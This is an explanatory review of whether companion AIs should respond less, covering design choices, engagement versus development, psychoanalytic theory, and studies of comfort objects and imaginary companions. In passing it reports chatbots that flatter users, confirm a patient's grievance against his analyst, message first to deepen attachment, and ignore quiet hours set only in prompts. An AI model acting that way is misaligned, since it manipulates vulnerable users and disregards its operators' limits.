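# Should companion AIs be designed to respond less?

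## What it means for a companion AI to respond less

A companion AI is an AI system that people use for friendship, emotional support or romance, whether or not its maker intended that. Replika and Character.AI are made for this purpose, but general chatbots can also take on the role. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) describes users who turn ChatGPT or Claude into a companion by giving it a persona, supplying it with a memory and keeping the relationship going themselves. Some definitions are narrower, such as the one adopted in *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which requires a companion to have enough intelligence, autonomy and social skill to maintain a long-term relationship. That would exclude someone who talks to ChatGPT every night through one bad week. The wider definition includes that person and is more useful for a question about pauses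 and silences.

Companion AIs typically answer at once, at any hour and for as long as the user likes. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a fact sheet for parents from the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, lists constant availability among the attractions for teenagers, along with frequent agreement, frequent compliments and support that requires nothing in return. Small children also draw comfort from blankets and stuffed animals, which never answer. The psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott called such things transitional objects. This contrast raises the question of whether a companion AI that answered less would help its users develop or would only be worse company.

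The number of people this concerns depends heavily on what a survey counts as companionship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support at least once in the previous twelve months. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. In the US, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that just 10% of all adults had ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship.

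*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a third figure, 27% of US adult internet users. Its qualifying uses include amusing oneself, which was the group's most common social use, at 66%. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely, which is about 5% of all adult internet users and close to Pew's 4%. So roughly one American adult in twenty uses AI for companionship in the narrow sense. The much larger figures also count advice, support or entertainment.

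Most of this use happens outside companion apps. Among the UK adults, 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and 5% used a product built for companionship. A design change limited to companion apps would therefore miss most of these people.

### Six design choices

Responsiveness is how quickly, fully, warmly and reliably a system answers its user, so "responding less" can mean at least six different changes to a product.

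| Design choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Slower replies | The companion waits twenty seconds before it answers a long, upset message. |
| Shorter replies | It answers in one sentence instead of five paragraphs. |
| Fewer messages the AI starts itself | It sends nothing until the user writes first. |
| Deferral | Asked what to text a friend after a quarrel, it asks what the user wants the friend to know. |
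| Limited availability | A session ends after thirty minutes, or the app stays silent from eleven at night until seven. |
| Less relationship-seeking behaviour | It says goodnight without adding that it will miss the user. |

Pacing means deliberately timing replies, in this case to slow them down. For companion AIs, Hwang and colleagues suggest "limited responsiveness" in the first conversations, when attachment can form after only a few exchanges, and deliberate pacing later on to prevent over-reliance. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tried long waits before each reply while designing a writing chatbot. They dropped them because a long lockout seemed out of proportion to a short conversational turn and risked feeling punitive, but they allow that such a wait may suit a product meant to get people to stop.

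Chen and Gero also built working versions of shorter replies and of deferral. One version of their chatbot gave a single sentence per turn, another answered only with Socratic questions, and a third made users draft their own answer before the model replied. They tested these and three other designs with 24 people on short writing tasks. All six took more work and time than an ordinary chatbot, and made people feel that the text was more their own. The study shows that such designs can work in a chat window, but its tasks did not involve being lonely or upset, so it does not show how well the designs would comfort people.

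Their test for a good obstacle does apply to companion AIs. They consider friction productive when it moves the user's effort towards the task, the user's own reasoning or the content of the reply. They rejected shaking text and random capital letters because these only made reading harder. By the same test, it may be useful for a companion to ask "what do you think she meant?", but probably not to show a loading symbol for a minute.

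Messages that the AI starts itself need a different kind of limit, because the user hasn't asked for anything. Feng and colleagues read the code of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four work assistants built on similar machinery. In these systems, a timer can wake the model while the user is away, and the model then chooses what to do. The assistants used this mechanism to keep tasks moving, while the companions' code more often made the relationship itself a sufficient reason to write. The researchers also found that quiet hours reliably block messages when program code enforces them, but that the model may not follow quiet hours that are only an instruction in its prompt. They did not run the systems and could not inspect commercial products, so their study can't show how often companions on the market write first.

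Limited availability covers any time when the companion is unreachable by design. The reason for the absence matters as much as its length. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests temporary timeouts after hostile exchanges, which would make the absence a consequence of the user's behavior. A session that ends at the same time every evening does not depend on how the user behaved, and there is no reason to expect users to react to both in the same way.

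The last choice is how much the AI acts like a friend. A relationship-seeking AI does this by claiming feelings, sharing things about itself and showing personal interest in the user. Kirk and colleagues also count humour and claims of lived experience as relationship-seeking. A less relationship-seeking companion can still be polite and useful and answer every message in full.

A product can be low on one of these six and high on another. Kirk and colleagues varied only relationship-seeking. They used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity, to make five versions of one language model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. Everyone in their main trial had the same schedule of five to ten minutes each weekday for four weeks. The trial therefore provides evidence about warmth but very little about speed or opening hours.

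Hwang and colleagues had 110 people who already had AI companions use a plain chatbot with no human-like design once a week for four weeks. The chatbot was low on both availability and relationship-seeking. Even so, by the third week, participants' views of it had begun to converge on their views of their own companions on most measures. Habit probably explains part of this, since participants brought expectations from their existing companions, and the less engaged participants were also more likely to drop out. Still, limited availability and a plain design did not stop people from treating the chatbot as a companion. An app could also be low on availability but very high on relationship-seeking, for example if it closed at eleven each night and reopened at seven with a message about how lonely the night was. That might well strengthen the pull that the closing hours were supposed to weaken.

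Refusing a harmful request is separate from all six, because it concerns what the system will help with. A companion can refuse instantly, warmly and at length to describe a method of self-harm, and keep talking until the user has reached someone. A user in danger is the clearest case for a fast and full response, even from a companion that responds sparingly at other times.

Technical delay is also separate, because a slow server or an outage affects users regardless of what they need at that moment, and nobody has told them when it will end. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) cites earlier research showing that users can feel an outage as a break in the relationship. Such distress is a reason for caution about sudden loss, but it is weak evidence about how users would react to a pause they knew was coming.

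### Development, satisfaction and engagement

Development here means a lasting gain in what the user can do without the AI, such as calming down after a bad day, thinking a problem through, or keeping up a friendship when it gets difficult. Calming down is part of self-regulation, the ability to manage one's own emotions, attention and behaviour without outside help. To find out whether any of these abilities has improved, a researcher has to assess the user when the AI is absent, preferably some weeks later.

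Companies usually measure satisfaction or engagement instead. A satisfaction metric is a rating or preference that users give during a conversation or soon after it. An engagement metric measures use, such as session length, number of turns or the share of users who come back. In the Elon University survey, 77% of those who use AI for social and personal purposes said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to it. That is a good result for satisfaction, but it doesn't measure whether users calm down faster alone than they did a year ago or can no longer do it alone.

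One reason the measures can differ is timing. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated conversations, while people use them for months. In their trial, users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others at the first session, on a scale of 0 to 100, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Choosing a version on first-session ratings would therefore have meant overestimating how much people would go on liking the relationship-seeking ones. Over the same weeks, separation distress, the sadness people felt when conversations ended, rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

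The other reason is practice. If the companion soothes the user or works out a reply to a difficult friend, the user gets the result without practicing the skill. A user who has to do more of this work may learn more but enjoy the conversation less. This argument is plausible but not yet established. Sometimes learning and enjoyment will rise together, because a person who is too upset to think may need calming before they can learn anything, and a full answer can serve as a model for next time. A companion that responds less can also irritate its user and teach nothing, so a drop in ratings doesn't show that a design is working.

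Hwang and colleagues also leave open whether reducing responsiveness would protect users or merely make the AI seem less competent. In their data, users who saw more agency in a companion, meaning more capacity to think, plan and act, also showed more signs of dependence, such as unpleasant feelings when they had to go without it. The study found associations, so it could not show what effect reducing responsiveness would have.

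Engagement and satisfaction can also diverge. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 77% of US teenagers had used AI in their free time, but only 11% of the teenage users enjoyed it "a lot". The institute suggests that teenagers may see AI as an ordinary tool, like a word processor, or, more worryingly, that they may be ambivalent about something they keep using. Hours of use are a poor measure of how much people like a product, let alone how much it benefits them.

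### Children, adolescents and adults

For young children, the question is how a toy that talks back affects their play and the time they spend with people. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026) note in *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* that back-and-forth exchange with a responsive caregiver is one of the main drivers of early development, which makes it odd to treat responsiveness as the problem. But children also learn from friction in human relationships, such as being misunderstood and making up afterwards, and a toy has no needs or hurt feelings of its own. At this age, the useful way to respond less may be to defer to an adult. One of the researchers watched children aged five and six play with an AI toy. When its battery ran down, the toy told the child to find a charger rather than ask a parent, and the five-year-old went searching the house.

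There is little research on this age group. The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital reviewed more than 30 policy and research documents on children and AI, and about 5% of them, perhaps two documents, dealt with relationships and attachment. Yet the Youth AI Safety Institute found that 36% of American 9-year-olds had already used an AI chatbot or companion, a figure that does not separate companionship from other uses.

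Adolescence is when people learn to handle frustration and conflict, largely with others their age. An always agreeable companion could replace that practice or serve as a rehearsal for it. Namvarpour and colleagues found accounts of both in 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had judged likely to come from teenagers. Posters described comfort and rehearsal, but also dependence and the loss of social life. The posts show that these effects can happen but provide little evidence of how common they are.

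Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, a survey from autumn 2025, found that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup asked a broader question of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% had used AI as a companion. Those who had were lonelier on average, but Gallup could not tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. A companion that responds less could help if companions make teenagers lonely, but if lonely teenagers seek out companions, it might take away some support without giving them a friend instead.

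Adults have mostly acquired these abilities already, so the question is more often whether they will keep them or come to depend on the AI for things they used to manage. Kirk and colleagues ran their month-long trial with adults, so the evidence for this age group is firmer than for the other two. Adults also have a stronger claim to decide how much company they want from a machine. In the Elon University survey, 59% of those who use AI for social and personal purposes would rather talk with friends and family, and 11% would rather talk with AI. One respondent, isolated by poor health, relied on AI to meet "my social needs". Quiet hours would be a loss for that person unless they led to something better.

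## Psychological theories of comfort, solitude and frustration

The case for companion AIs that respond less rests largely on ideas about how small children learn to manage without help. Psychoanalysts and psychologists developed most of these ideas decades ago, mainly by treating patients and watching children. The ideas offer possible reasons why a less responsive companion might help someone, but they aren't evidence that it does.

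### The blanket and the mother

A transitional object is the first thing a baby treats as a possession that is not part of its own body. Winnicott (1958), in *Transitional Objects and Transitional Phenomena*, a reprint of a paper from the early 1950s, wrote that attachment to such an object begins between four and twelve months. He counted a corner of blanket, a bundle of wool, a tune or even a mannerism, as long as the baby came to need it to go to sleep and keep anxiety away. One boy, whom he calls Y, took to the end of a blanket soon after weaning, tickled his nose with the loose wool and named it his "Baa". Whenever someone gave it to him, he sucked it and calmed down, and near bedtime he fell asleep within minutes.

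Winnicott lists seven qualities of the baby's relationship with such an object. The baby assumes rights over it, and adults go along with this. The baby cuddles it, loves it excitedly and damages it. It must never change unless the baby changes it, so a mother who washes a smelly blanket may ruin it. It must survive love, hatred and plain aggression. It must seem to give warmth, move, have texture, or otherwise have "vitality or reality of its own". Adults see it as coming from outside, but for the baby it comes neither from outside nor from within. Finally, it loses its importance over some years.

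A child's blanket never answers, but it must seem to the child to have some vitality, and silence is not among the seven qualities. This complicates the usual contrast between a silent blanket and a talking machine. A companion AI has plenty of vitality but does worse on other qualities. A company that updates the model changes the companion without asking the user, and the timeouts that *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests after hostile exchanges would mean that the companion did not survive the user's anger. A child can also have the blanket at any hour of the night, so the blanket is a poor argument for closing a companion app at a set time.

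Nobody takes a transitional object away. According to Winnicott, a healthy child's object gradually passes into "limbo", neither forgotten nor mourned, because the child's interest has spread to play and eventually to art, religion and the rest of culture. He described addiction as a way this can go wrong, a regression to the early stage at which nobody questions the object.

In this theory, a "good enough" mother, who need not be the biological one, begins by adapting almost completely to her baby's needs, then adapts less and less as the baby becomes able to deal with her failures. The baby copes by learning that frustration is temporary, by beginning to think, and by remembering, fantasising and dreaming. A mother who meets every need exactly for too long can disturb the baby, since something that behaves perfectly is "no better than an hallucination".

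This is the closest the paper comes to criticizing a companion that is always available. But the nearly perfect response has to come first, and the reduction has to match the child's growing ability. Winnicott remarks that "the mere termination of breast feeding is not a weaning", and the same could be true of cutting off an app.

If the real caregiver fails for long enough, the child's inner image of her goes dead and the blanket loses its meaning. So a comfort object can stand in for a dependable person who is away, but it can't make up for never having had one. The evidence for all this is thin by present standards. Winnicott compares two brothers in some detail, sets out seven children from one family in a table, and says he left out further cases to avoid making the phenomenon look rare.

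### Alone with someone there

The closest model for a quiet companion is in Winnicott's 1958 paper on the capacity to be alone, reprinted in *The maturational processes and the facilitating environment* (1965). He meant more by this capacity than tolerating physical isolation, and a prisoner in solitary confinement may be unable to be alone in Winnicott's sense. He argues that people acquire the capacity through the paradoxical experience of being alone as a small child while their mother is present.

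The mother in this account is reliably there and makes no demands, so the child can stop reacting to things or pursuing anything and drift until an impulse arrives that feels like the child's own. In time the child comes to carry the sense of a reliable presence within and can manage without the mother there. A child who never gets to drift like this risks "a false life built on reactions to external stimuli". Similarly, when a patient fell silent, even for a whole session, Winnicott took it as an achievement, perhaps the first time the patient had managed to be alone.

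This model supports designing a companion AI that stays open and waits for the user. An AI that messages first makes the kind of demand that the mother does not make. A closed app doesn't fit the model either, because the child needs the mother to be present.

It is less clear whether a silent chat window counts as presence. Winnicott allows a cot or a pram to represent the mother for the moment, so she need not do or say anything. But the cot works because the child trusts that a particular person still exists and will come. Someone looking at an idle chat window may have no such trust. The mother's timing is also hard to copy. *Pragmatism or idealism* (Xie, Yan and Peng, 2023), a review of Winnicott's work, describes the good-enough mother as there when the child needs her and ready to back off when the child does not. A twenty-second pause or a nightly closing time does not adjust to what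 the user needs at that moment.

### Frustration in the right amount

In *The Disorders of the Self and their Treatment*, Kohut and Wolf (1978), psychoanalysts who treated people with fragile self-esteem, explain in more detail how disappointment might build an ability. In their theory, a small child experiences a parent almost as part of itself and borrows the parent's admiration and calm. The parent then fails in small, non-traumatic ways, and the child gradually takes over what the parent used to do.

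Their example is a parent who shares a child's delight in showing off and, a minute later, when the child has become anxious and over-excited, gently curbs the display. They call such moments "optimal frustrations" and pair them with "optimal gratifications". They insist that the process cannot start until someone has responded well enough to the child's needs.

Bacal (2017), in *La responsividad óptima y el proceso terapéutico*, the Spanish translation of a 1985 paper, writes that Kohut never satisfactorily defined what counts as optimal. The nearest thing to a definition comes from 1963, when Kohut and Seitz described a delay long enough for tension to rise and for the child to seek satisfaction in fantasy, but short enough that real satisfaction arrives before the child despairs. This is almost a specification for pacing, but it doesn't say how long the delay should be. Kohut and Seitz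 also thought that manner mattered. A mother's harsh "No" frightens the child, while a gentle "No" to the same thing teaches, especially if it comes with an acceptable substitute.

Bacal wanted therapists to stop thinking in terms of frustration. He thought their job was to understand each patient and give whatever response would help that patient most at that moment, which he called optimal responsiveness. One of Kohut's own cases supports this view. Mr U's mother and grandmother had gratified his wishes throughout his childhood, but Kohut blamed their indulgence less than their failure to notice and admire his growing abilities. A companion AI that flatters its user all day could fail that person in the same way, and halving its messages would not fix this.

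Several other followers of Kohut proposed replacements for the term "optimal frustration". MacIsaac, in *Optimal Frustration*, calls it an endangered concept, although Kohut had insisted that it was essential to a cure. A designer who cites optimal frustration to justify pauses is relying on an idea that Kohut's own school disputed.

### From conversation to inner speech

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky described how children come to do alone what they first did in exchanges with other people. In *Thinking and Speech* (1934), he held that children first use speech with others, then talk aloud to themselves while they are busy with something, and finally talk to themselves silently. Talking aloud to oneself is now called private speech, but Vygotsky used Jean Piaget's term, egocentric speech.

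Piaget believed that when young children talk to themselves, the talk merely accompanies whatever they are doing and dies out as they become more sociable. Vygotsky believed that it turns into thought. Children in his experiments talked to themselves more when a task became difficult, which suggests that the talk helped them. The amount fell to almost nothing by school age, but what remained went from hardly differing from ordinary speech at three to being hardest for others to understand at seven. If the habit were dying out because children were becoming more sociable, it ought to have grown more like ordinary speech. Vygotsky compared the change to a child who stops counting on its fingers but can still count.

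This gives some reason to worry about a companion that always supplies the next thought. But Vygotsky regarded it as a general law that children first exercise higher mental abilities with other people and only later on their own. On this theory, children need to have conversations aloud before they can have them silently in their heads, so a companion that said little from the start would give them little to take in.

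### The argument for answering less

Together, these theories suggest an argument in four steps:

1. A blanket or toy does not reply, so the child supplies the missing reply.
2. Supplying it exercises a capacity, such as calming oneself or imagining what someone else would say.
3. An AI that answers removes the need to supply anything.
4. An AI that answers less restores the need, and with it the exercise.

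Children do invent the other side of a relationship. Angus, an eleven-year-old with an ordinary grasp of reality, told Winnicott that he had given away a purple toy rabbit because it was naughty. It used to fall off the chest of drawers, and it still visited him. But Y just sucked his Baa and went to sleep, without any conversation. Much of a blanket's comfort seems to come from touch and habit, which don't call for a reply, so the first step fits dolls, named animals and invisible friends much better than it fits blankets.

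It is harder to tell whether children develop a skill by inventing a toy's reply. A child who calms down with a teddy bear may be practising a skill or using one already gained through good care. Studies of children with comfort objects and imaginary companions also have difficulty separating these explanations.

Sometimes the adult's activity also starts the child's imagining. Arzy (2021), in *Agency, Ownership and the Potential Space*, retells the psychoanalyst Thomas Ogden's observation of a two-and-a-half-year-old who had become terrified of baths. The boy sat rigid in four inches of water and ignored his toys until his mother told him she would like some tea. Then he relaxed, used an empty shampoo bottle for the milk and blew on her tea to cool it. His fear returned when she reached for the washcloth, and she had to reassure him and ask for more tea before he would play again. He did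 plenty of imagining, but her requests prompted it, and nothing in the story suggests that waiting quietly would have done so.

*Diary* (Turkle, 2006) gives the best support for the idea that a machine that responds takes over the child's part in play. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, points out that a traditional doll did nothing, so the child had to imagine that it wanted a hug. A digital doll cries inconsolably or announces that it is time to get dressed for school. With such toys, she writes, "projection gives way to engagement". She had already made this point in Edge's *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (2000), where she gave up her old comparison of computers to an inkblot test because the newer machines "demand engagement".

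Some examples in Turkle's essay don't fit the contrast neatly. In a nursing home outside Boston, a woman whose son had broken off contact decided Paro, a robot seal that reacts to voice and touch, was sad too. She stroked it and told it she knew it was hard. Although Paro responded to her, she still imagined its feelings.

The early chatbot ELIZA is an even better counterexample. It answered every message, often with a question such as why the user felt so negatively about their mother. At the time, Turkle thought people knowingly talked to it "as if" it were a person, and that it was no more threatening than an interactive diary. Thirty years later, she wondered whether she had underestimated the connection. Even so, ELIZA's replies were a form of deferral that left nearly all the content to the user. An answer removes the need for effort when it does the user's thinking or feeling for them.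 A companion can avoid such answers and still reply at once.

The weakest step in the argument is the last, the claim that answering less would restore the need. The user of a companion AI knows that it could have answered, whereas a blanket has no reply to withhold. During Turkle's research at MIT, a sociable robot called Kismet malfunctioned in front of a 12-year-old named Estelle. Munkittrick (2011) relates in *The Turkle Test* that she became convinced it had gone quiet because it didn't like her, turned sullen and went off to fill up on the researchers' snacks. Estelle did supply the missing reply, as the argument predicts, but she imagined a rejection. She was only one child, and nobody had told her to expect a silence. Experiments with unresponsive parents and with social exclusion test such reactions more carefully.

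The theories also assume that the child has someone dependable. The mother can sit quietly because the child trusts her, and small frustrations help a child whose needs someone has already met. A lonely person may have turned to a companion AI because they have nobody like that. If the companion is the most dependable thing in this person's life, making it less dependable removes the condition under which frustration was supposed to help.

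In a more defensible version of the argument, the companion would answer fully at first and gradually hold back as each user became able to do more alone. It would remain available, and the user would know why it had paused. This would be difficult to build because a chatbot often has only text to go on, whereas a mother can see from her baby's face how much it can bear. None of these theories provides a measure that a designer could program.

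### Psychoanalysts on chatbots

Psychoanalysts have always applied ideas about infancy to adults, and some have recently applied them to chatbots. The hopeful ones treat the chatbot as a new kind of transitional space. Schimmenti and Costanzo (2026), in *Between echo and presence*, see it as a provisional companion with which people can reflect on themselves, play and rehearse relationships, although it may also misread them or make them dependent. *Fear and Prompting* uses Winnicott's idea to present AI in a less hostile way, as something neither wholly inside the user's mind nor wholly outside it.

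In *From Mnemosyne to the Synthetic Dead Mother?*, Pizarro Bravo and Leão Miranda fear that a chatbot could affect its user like the "dead mother" described by the psychoanalyst André Green, a living mother so depressed that she draws her child into her own emptiness. They fear this because the chatbot sounds affectionate but feels nothing, and because its "unceasing presence" gives the user no chance to separate from it or mourn it.

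This may not be an argument for quiet hours, although it sounds like one, because they also think that a chatbot lacks real presence and that absence requires presence first. On their view, an app that shut for the night might not give its user a real absence to cope with. They offer the idea tentatively, pending further evidence, and they propose guardrails, regulation and less intensive use by vulnerable adults.

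Damage's *Mirroring and Pseudo-Empathy* (2025) blames availability more directly. It argues that round-the-clock access worsened dependency, delusion and isolation in two cases reported in the news, one involving a teenager's suicide and the other AI-induced psychosis. It also criticizes chatbots for flattering their users, and news reports cannot show whether availability or flattery caused the harm.

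The psychoanalyst Danielle Knafo draws on Kohut in *Dear Dr Danielle*, an advice column published by the American Psychoanalytic Association. She writes that chatbots offer "mirroring without limit", whereas people need optimal frustration from someone who pushes back. She leaves out the gratifications that Kohut and Wolf considered equally necessary. She also objects to "infinite availability", but she mostly argues for disagreement, so a chatbot that instantly told its user "I think you were unfair to her" would come closer to what she wants than one that took a minute to say something flattering.

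In *The Inner Negotiator*, Qiao gives the most detailed clinical account of two severely traumatised patients. One of them, M, had been in frequent analysis for several years and used ChatGPT most heavily during his analyst's holidays. He instructed it in a long prompt to help him name his feelings and never to rush to solutions. When he wanted help with a second email to someone who had not replied to his first, it told him he was feeling anxious and suggested he pause before writing again.

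When upset, M could talk to ChatGPT for hours, and Qiao thinks its constant readiness to respond fed his grandiose moods. M also noticed that when the voice function misheard him, it replied with confident sympathy to something he hadn't said, which left him feeling "hollowed out". Qiao sees this disillusionment as the transitional object serving its purpose. In recent months M has used ChatGPT much less, without being asked to.

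The other patient, N, was early in treatment and came once a week. He talked to AI constantly and used it to confirm that his analyst was failing him, and it agreed. Qiao attributes the difference to M's years of analysis, which had taught him to observe himself, but concedes that this view may be too optimistic and that Qiao and M may have been admiring M's sophistication together to avoid something more uncomfortable. Two disguised cases cannot settle the matter. M did put ChatGPT down of his own accord, much as a child puts down a blanket, and nobody had blocked his access at night or slowed its replies. But it had sometimes checked his impulses because he had told it to, and he had an analyst to return to after the holiday.

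## Studies of children with comfort objects and imaginary companions

Researchers can test whether blankets comfort children with an experiment in which they give a child a blanket or take it away. They can't assign imaginary companions as easily, so most studies of them compare children who already have one with children who don't, which makes the results much harder to interpret.

### What comfort objects do

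In 1975 the psychologists Richard Passman and Paul Weisberg watched young children in an unfamiliar playroom. *Attachment to inanimate objects and early childcare* (Fortuna, Baor and colleagues, 2014) summarises this and some later experiments. Children who had the object they were attached to played and explored without distress for as long as children whose mothers were in the room. Children who had an object they weren't attached to did so for less time. Neither group's object responded, yet the attached children benefited more, which casts doubt on the idea that a blanket helps because it doesn't respond.

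Halonen and Passman (1978), in *Pacifiers' Effects upon Play and Separations from the Mother for the One-Year-Old*, ran a similar test with 48 one-year-olds, who had their mother, a pacifier or nothing familiar with them. Babies with a pacifier generally played more and tolerated longer separations than babies with nothing familiar, but did less well than babies whose mothers were there. The pacifier helped even babies whose mothers had not rated them as attached to one, though it tended to help more when the attachment was stronger. Earlier work had linked sucking with physical calm in newborns, so a pacifier may help a baby even if it means nothing to them.

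The firmest result comes from medical examinations. In *The Presence of Security Blankets or Mothers (or Both) Affects Distress*, Ybarra, Passman and Eisenberg (2000) randomly assigned 64 three-year-olds, some of them attached to a blanket, to go through four routine procedures with their mother, a blanket, both or neither. They judged distress from behaviour and physiological measurements. For children attached to a blanket, the blanket reduced distress as much as a mother did, and having both was no better than having one. If the children were split evenly by attachment and condition, each group had only about eight, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference between mothers and blankets.

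No object did better than a mother, who can respond, in any of these experiments. Children also seem to prefer their mothers when they can choose. In *Preferences for Mothers and Security Blankets and Their Effectiveness as Reinforcers*, Passman and Adams tested 100 preschool children, who picked their mother more often than a blanket.

A blanket may matter more to a child who seeks less comfort from its mother. In *Relations between children's attachments to their mothers and to security blankets* (2004), 67 toddlers first went through the Strange Situation, a standard test of how a small child copes when its mother leaves and comes back. The researchers then left each toddler in a new playroom with a stranger and a blanket. The children who stayed longest were attached to their blanket and avoidant towards their mother, meaning they tended not to turn to her when upset. However, every child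 had a blanket, so the study cannot show how long the same children would have stayed without one. Avoidance is also much milder than the failure of care that Winnicott thought would make a blanket lose its meaning.

Some of the comfort probably comes from touch. Ko, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Transitional Object Attachment and Emotion Regulation*, asked 30 students in Taiwan who were still attached to an object to bring it to the laboratory. The students spent up to ten minutes on university entrance questions and then had five minutes to relax. The researchers let a randomly chosen group touch their objects while they relaxed and forbade the others to. The students who could touch their objects had more variable heart rates, a sign of recovery from stress. However, the other students may have been annoyed at having their objects so close without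 being allowed to touch them. They also breathed faster throughout, even before the test, so the two groups may have differed from the start. If touch matters this much, studies of blankets have little bearing on chat windows, which users can't hold.

Many comfort objects don't have a face. Fortuna and colleagues asked Israeli mothers about 1,122 pairs of three-year-old twins and found that 33% of the children had at some point been attached to an object. Of these children, 57% had a blanket or another piece of soft cloth, very often a cloth nappy, and only 31% had a soft doll or teddy bear.

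The same study found that both genes and upbringing affect who becomes attached to a comfort object. When one identical twin had a comfort object, the other did too in 87% of cases, compared with 69% for non-identical twins of the same sex. Among children in full-day childcare, 35.6% had one, compared with 27.3% of those in half-day childcare, although childcare explained very little of the overall variation. Rates have reached 60% in some Western samples and are lower in cultures where small children stay close to their mothers day and night. Children evidently don't need a comfort object to develop normally.

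None of this shows that a blanket teaches a child to calm down alone. The playroom and medical experiments measured children only while they had the object with them. Education Week's *Linus Vindicated ‘Blanket Habit’ Doesn't Hurt, Study Finds* (1981) reports a study by Miriam Sherman and colleagues of 171 children aged 9 to 13, in which those with a security blanket did not differ from the rest in adaptability or independence. This suggests that a blanket doesn't make a child dependent, but it gives no sign of a lasting benefit. Among the students in Taiwan, those with an attachment object reported managing their emotions no better or worse than 15 students without one.

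### What children with imaginary companions can do

An imaginary companion may be an invisible character or a toy to which the child has given a lasting personality. Taylor and Mottweiler (2008), in *Imaginary Companions*, estimate that about 65% of children have one at some point up to the age of seven, or 37% if toys don't count. In a study publicised by the University of Washington (2004), 31% of school-age children were playing with one at the time, compared with 28% of preschoolers. Children with imaginary companions tend to be less shy than others, and Taylor and Mottweiler reject the stereotype of the shy, withdrawn child who invents a friend for lack of a real one.

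The finding most relevant to self-regulation concerns private speech, the talking to oneself that Vygotsky thought turned into silent thought. For *Individual differences in children's private speech* (2013), Davis, Meins and Fernyhough filmed 148 five-year-olds playing for about five minutes with props from a pretend ice cream parlour. About a week later, 68 of the children told an interviewer they had a pretend friend. During the filmed play, these 68 had whispered, muttered or silently mouthed words an average of 3.02 times, against 1.00 for the others. Researchers regard such half-silent talk as the most mature kind of private speech, because it is closest to inner speech. The difference held after Davis and colleagues allowed for vocabulary, social class and how much each child talked, but it shrank to 1.94 against 0.84 when they left out six children with extreme scores.

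Private speech seems to help children think. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, children planned less well when they were unable to talk to themselves. If talking with a companion develops private speech, children who have had their companion longer should have more developed private speech. But among the children whose mothers knew about the companion, how long it had existed made no difference.

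The researchers also counted how often the children spoke to toys or on their behalf, such as asking a teddy what it wanted and then ordering strawberry for it. This and other make-believe talk were together slightly more common among children with companions, but the difference reversed when the researchers excluded outliers. Some of the whispering probably contained dialogue too, but nobody could make out the words.

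The evidence on imagination comes largely from adults recalling their childhoods. For *Imaginary Companions in Childhood* (2015), Firth, Alderson-Day and colleagues asked 60 students to picture a beach, a market, a museum and a forest and to describe each in as much detail as they could. The 20 students who remembered having an imaginary companion made 101.8 statements on average, compared with 66.4 for the others. They described more objects and sensations, and more than twice as many thoughts, feelings and actions. But the task favours people who talk fluently, and the researchers did not measure verbal ability.

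Firth and colleagues also mention an older study in which children with imaginary companions were willing to wait longer than other children during a game, and easily slipped into imaginative play while they waited. Users of a slow companion AI would have to wait in a similar way. The result suggests that imaginative people might mind the pauses less, though pauses would not necessarily make other people more imaginative.

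Davis, Slater and colleagues surveyed 124 parents of autistic children aged 5 to 12 for *Autistic children who create imaginary companions* (2022). Almost half said their child had created a companion. These parents rated their children's social skills at 88.3 on average, on a scale from 35 to 140, compared with 72.0 among the other parents. They also rated their children higher on understanding other people's beliefs and emotions. The differences remained after the researchers allowed for communication ability. However, the same parent reported both the companion and the skills, and a parent who pays close attention to a child's play may notice more of both. Children with companions were more interested in making friends, but did not have significantly more close friends.

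Studies of other children have had mixed results. In Davis, Meins and Fernyhough's *Children with Imaginary Companions Focus on Mental Characteristics* (2014), five-year-olds with imaginary companions were more likely than their classmates to describe a best friend by what went on in the friend's mind. They did no better on tests of understanding what other people know or believe, and adults did not report kinder behaviour or fewer behavioural problems. *The Validation of the Free Fantasy Questionnaire for Children and Adolescents* cites research in which adolescents with an imaginary companion had no more friends than their peers, were no closer to their friends and were no better at taking another person's perspective. It also cites evidence that having a companion did not predict later mental illness, even among children at high risk. Having an imaginary companion therefore looks harmless,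 and any social advantage may be narrow or temporary.

### Whether the companion or the imagination comes first

A child who is already good at guessing what others think will probably find it easy and enjoyable to invent a friend. She would then do better than her classmates on tests of imagination or social understanding even if the friend had taught her nothing. Davis and colleagues controlled for vocabulary, but researchers can't control for everything that might lead a child both to invent a companion and to do well on the test, such as a love of fantasy or parents who enjoy pretending.

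Following children over time should help, but there is little longitudinal evidence. *Goal Attribution toward Non-Human Objects during Infancy Predicts Imaginary Companion Status* describes 19 Japanese children whom researchers first tested as babies. Those who had reacted as if non-human objects had goals were more likely to have an imaginary companion as preschoolers. This suggests that a readiness to see minds in things comes before the companion. But only four of the 19 had no companion, so the comparison depends on very few children.

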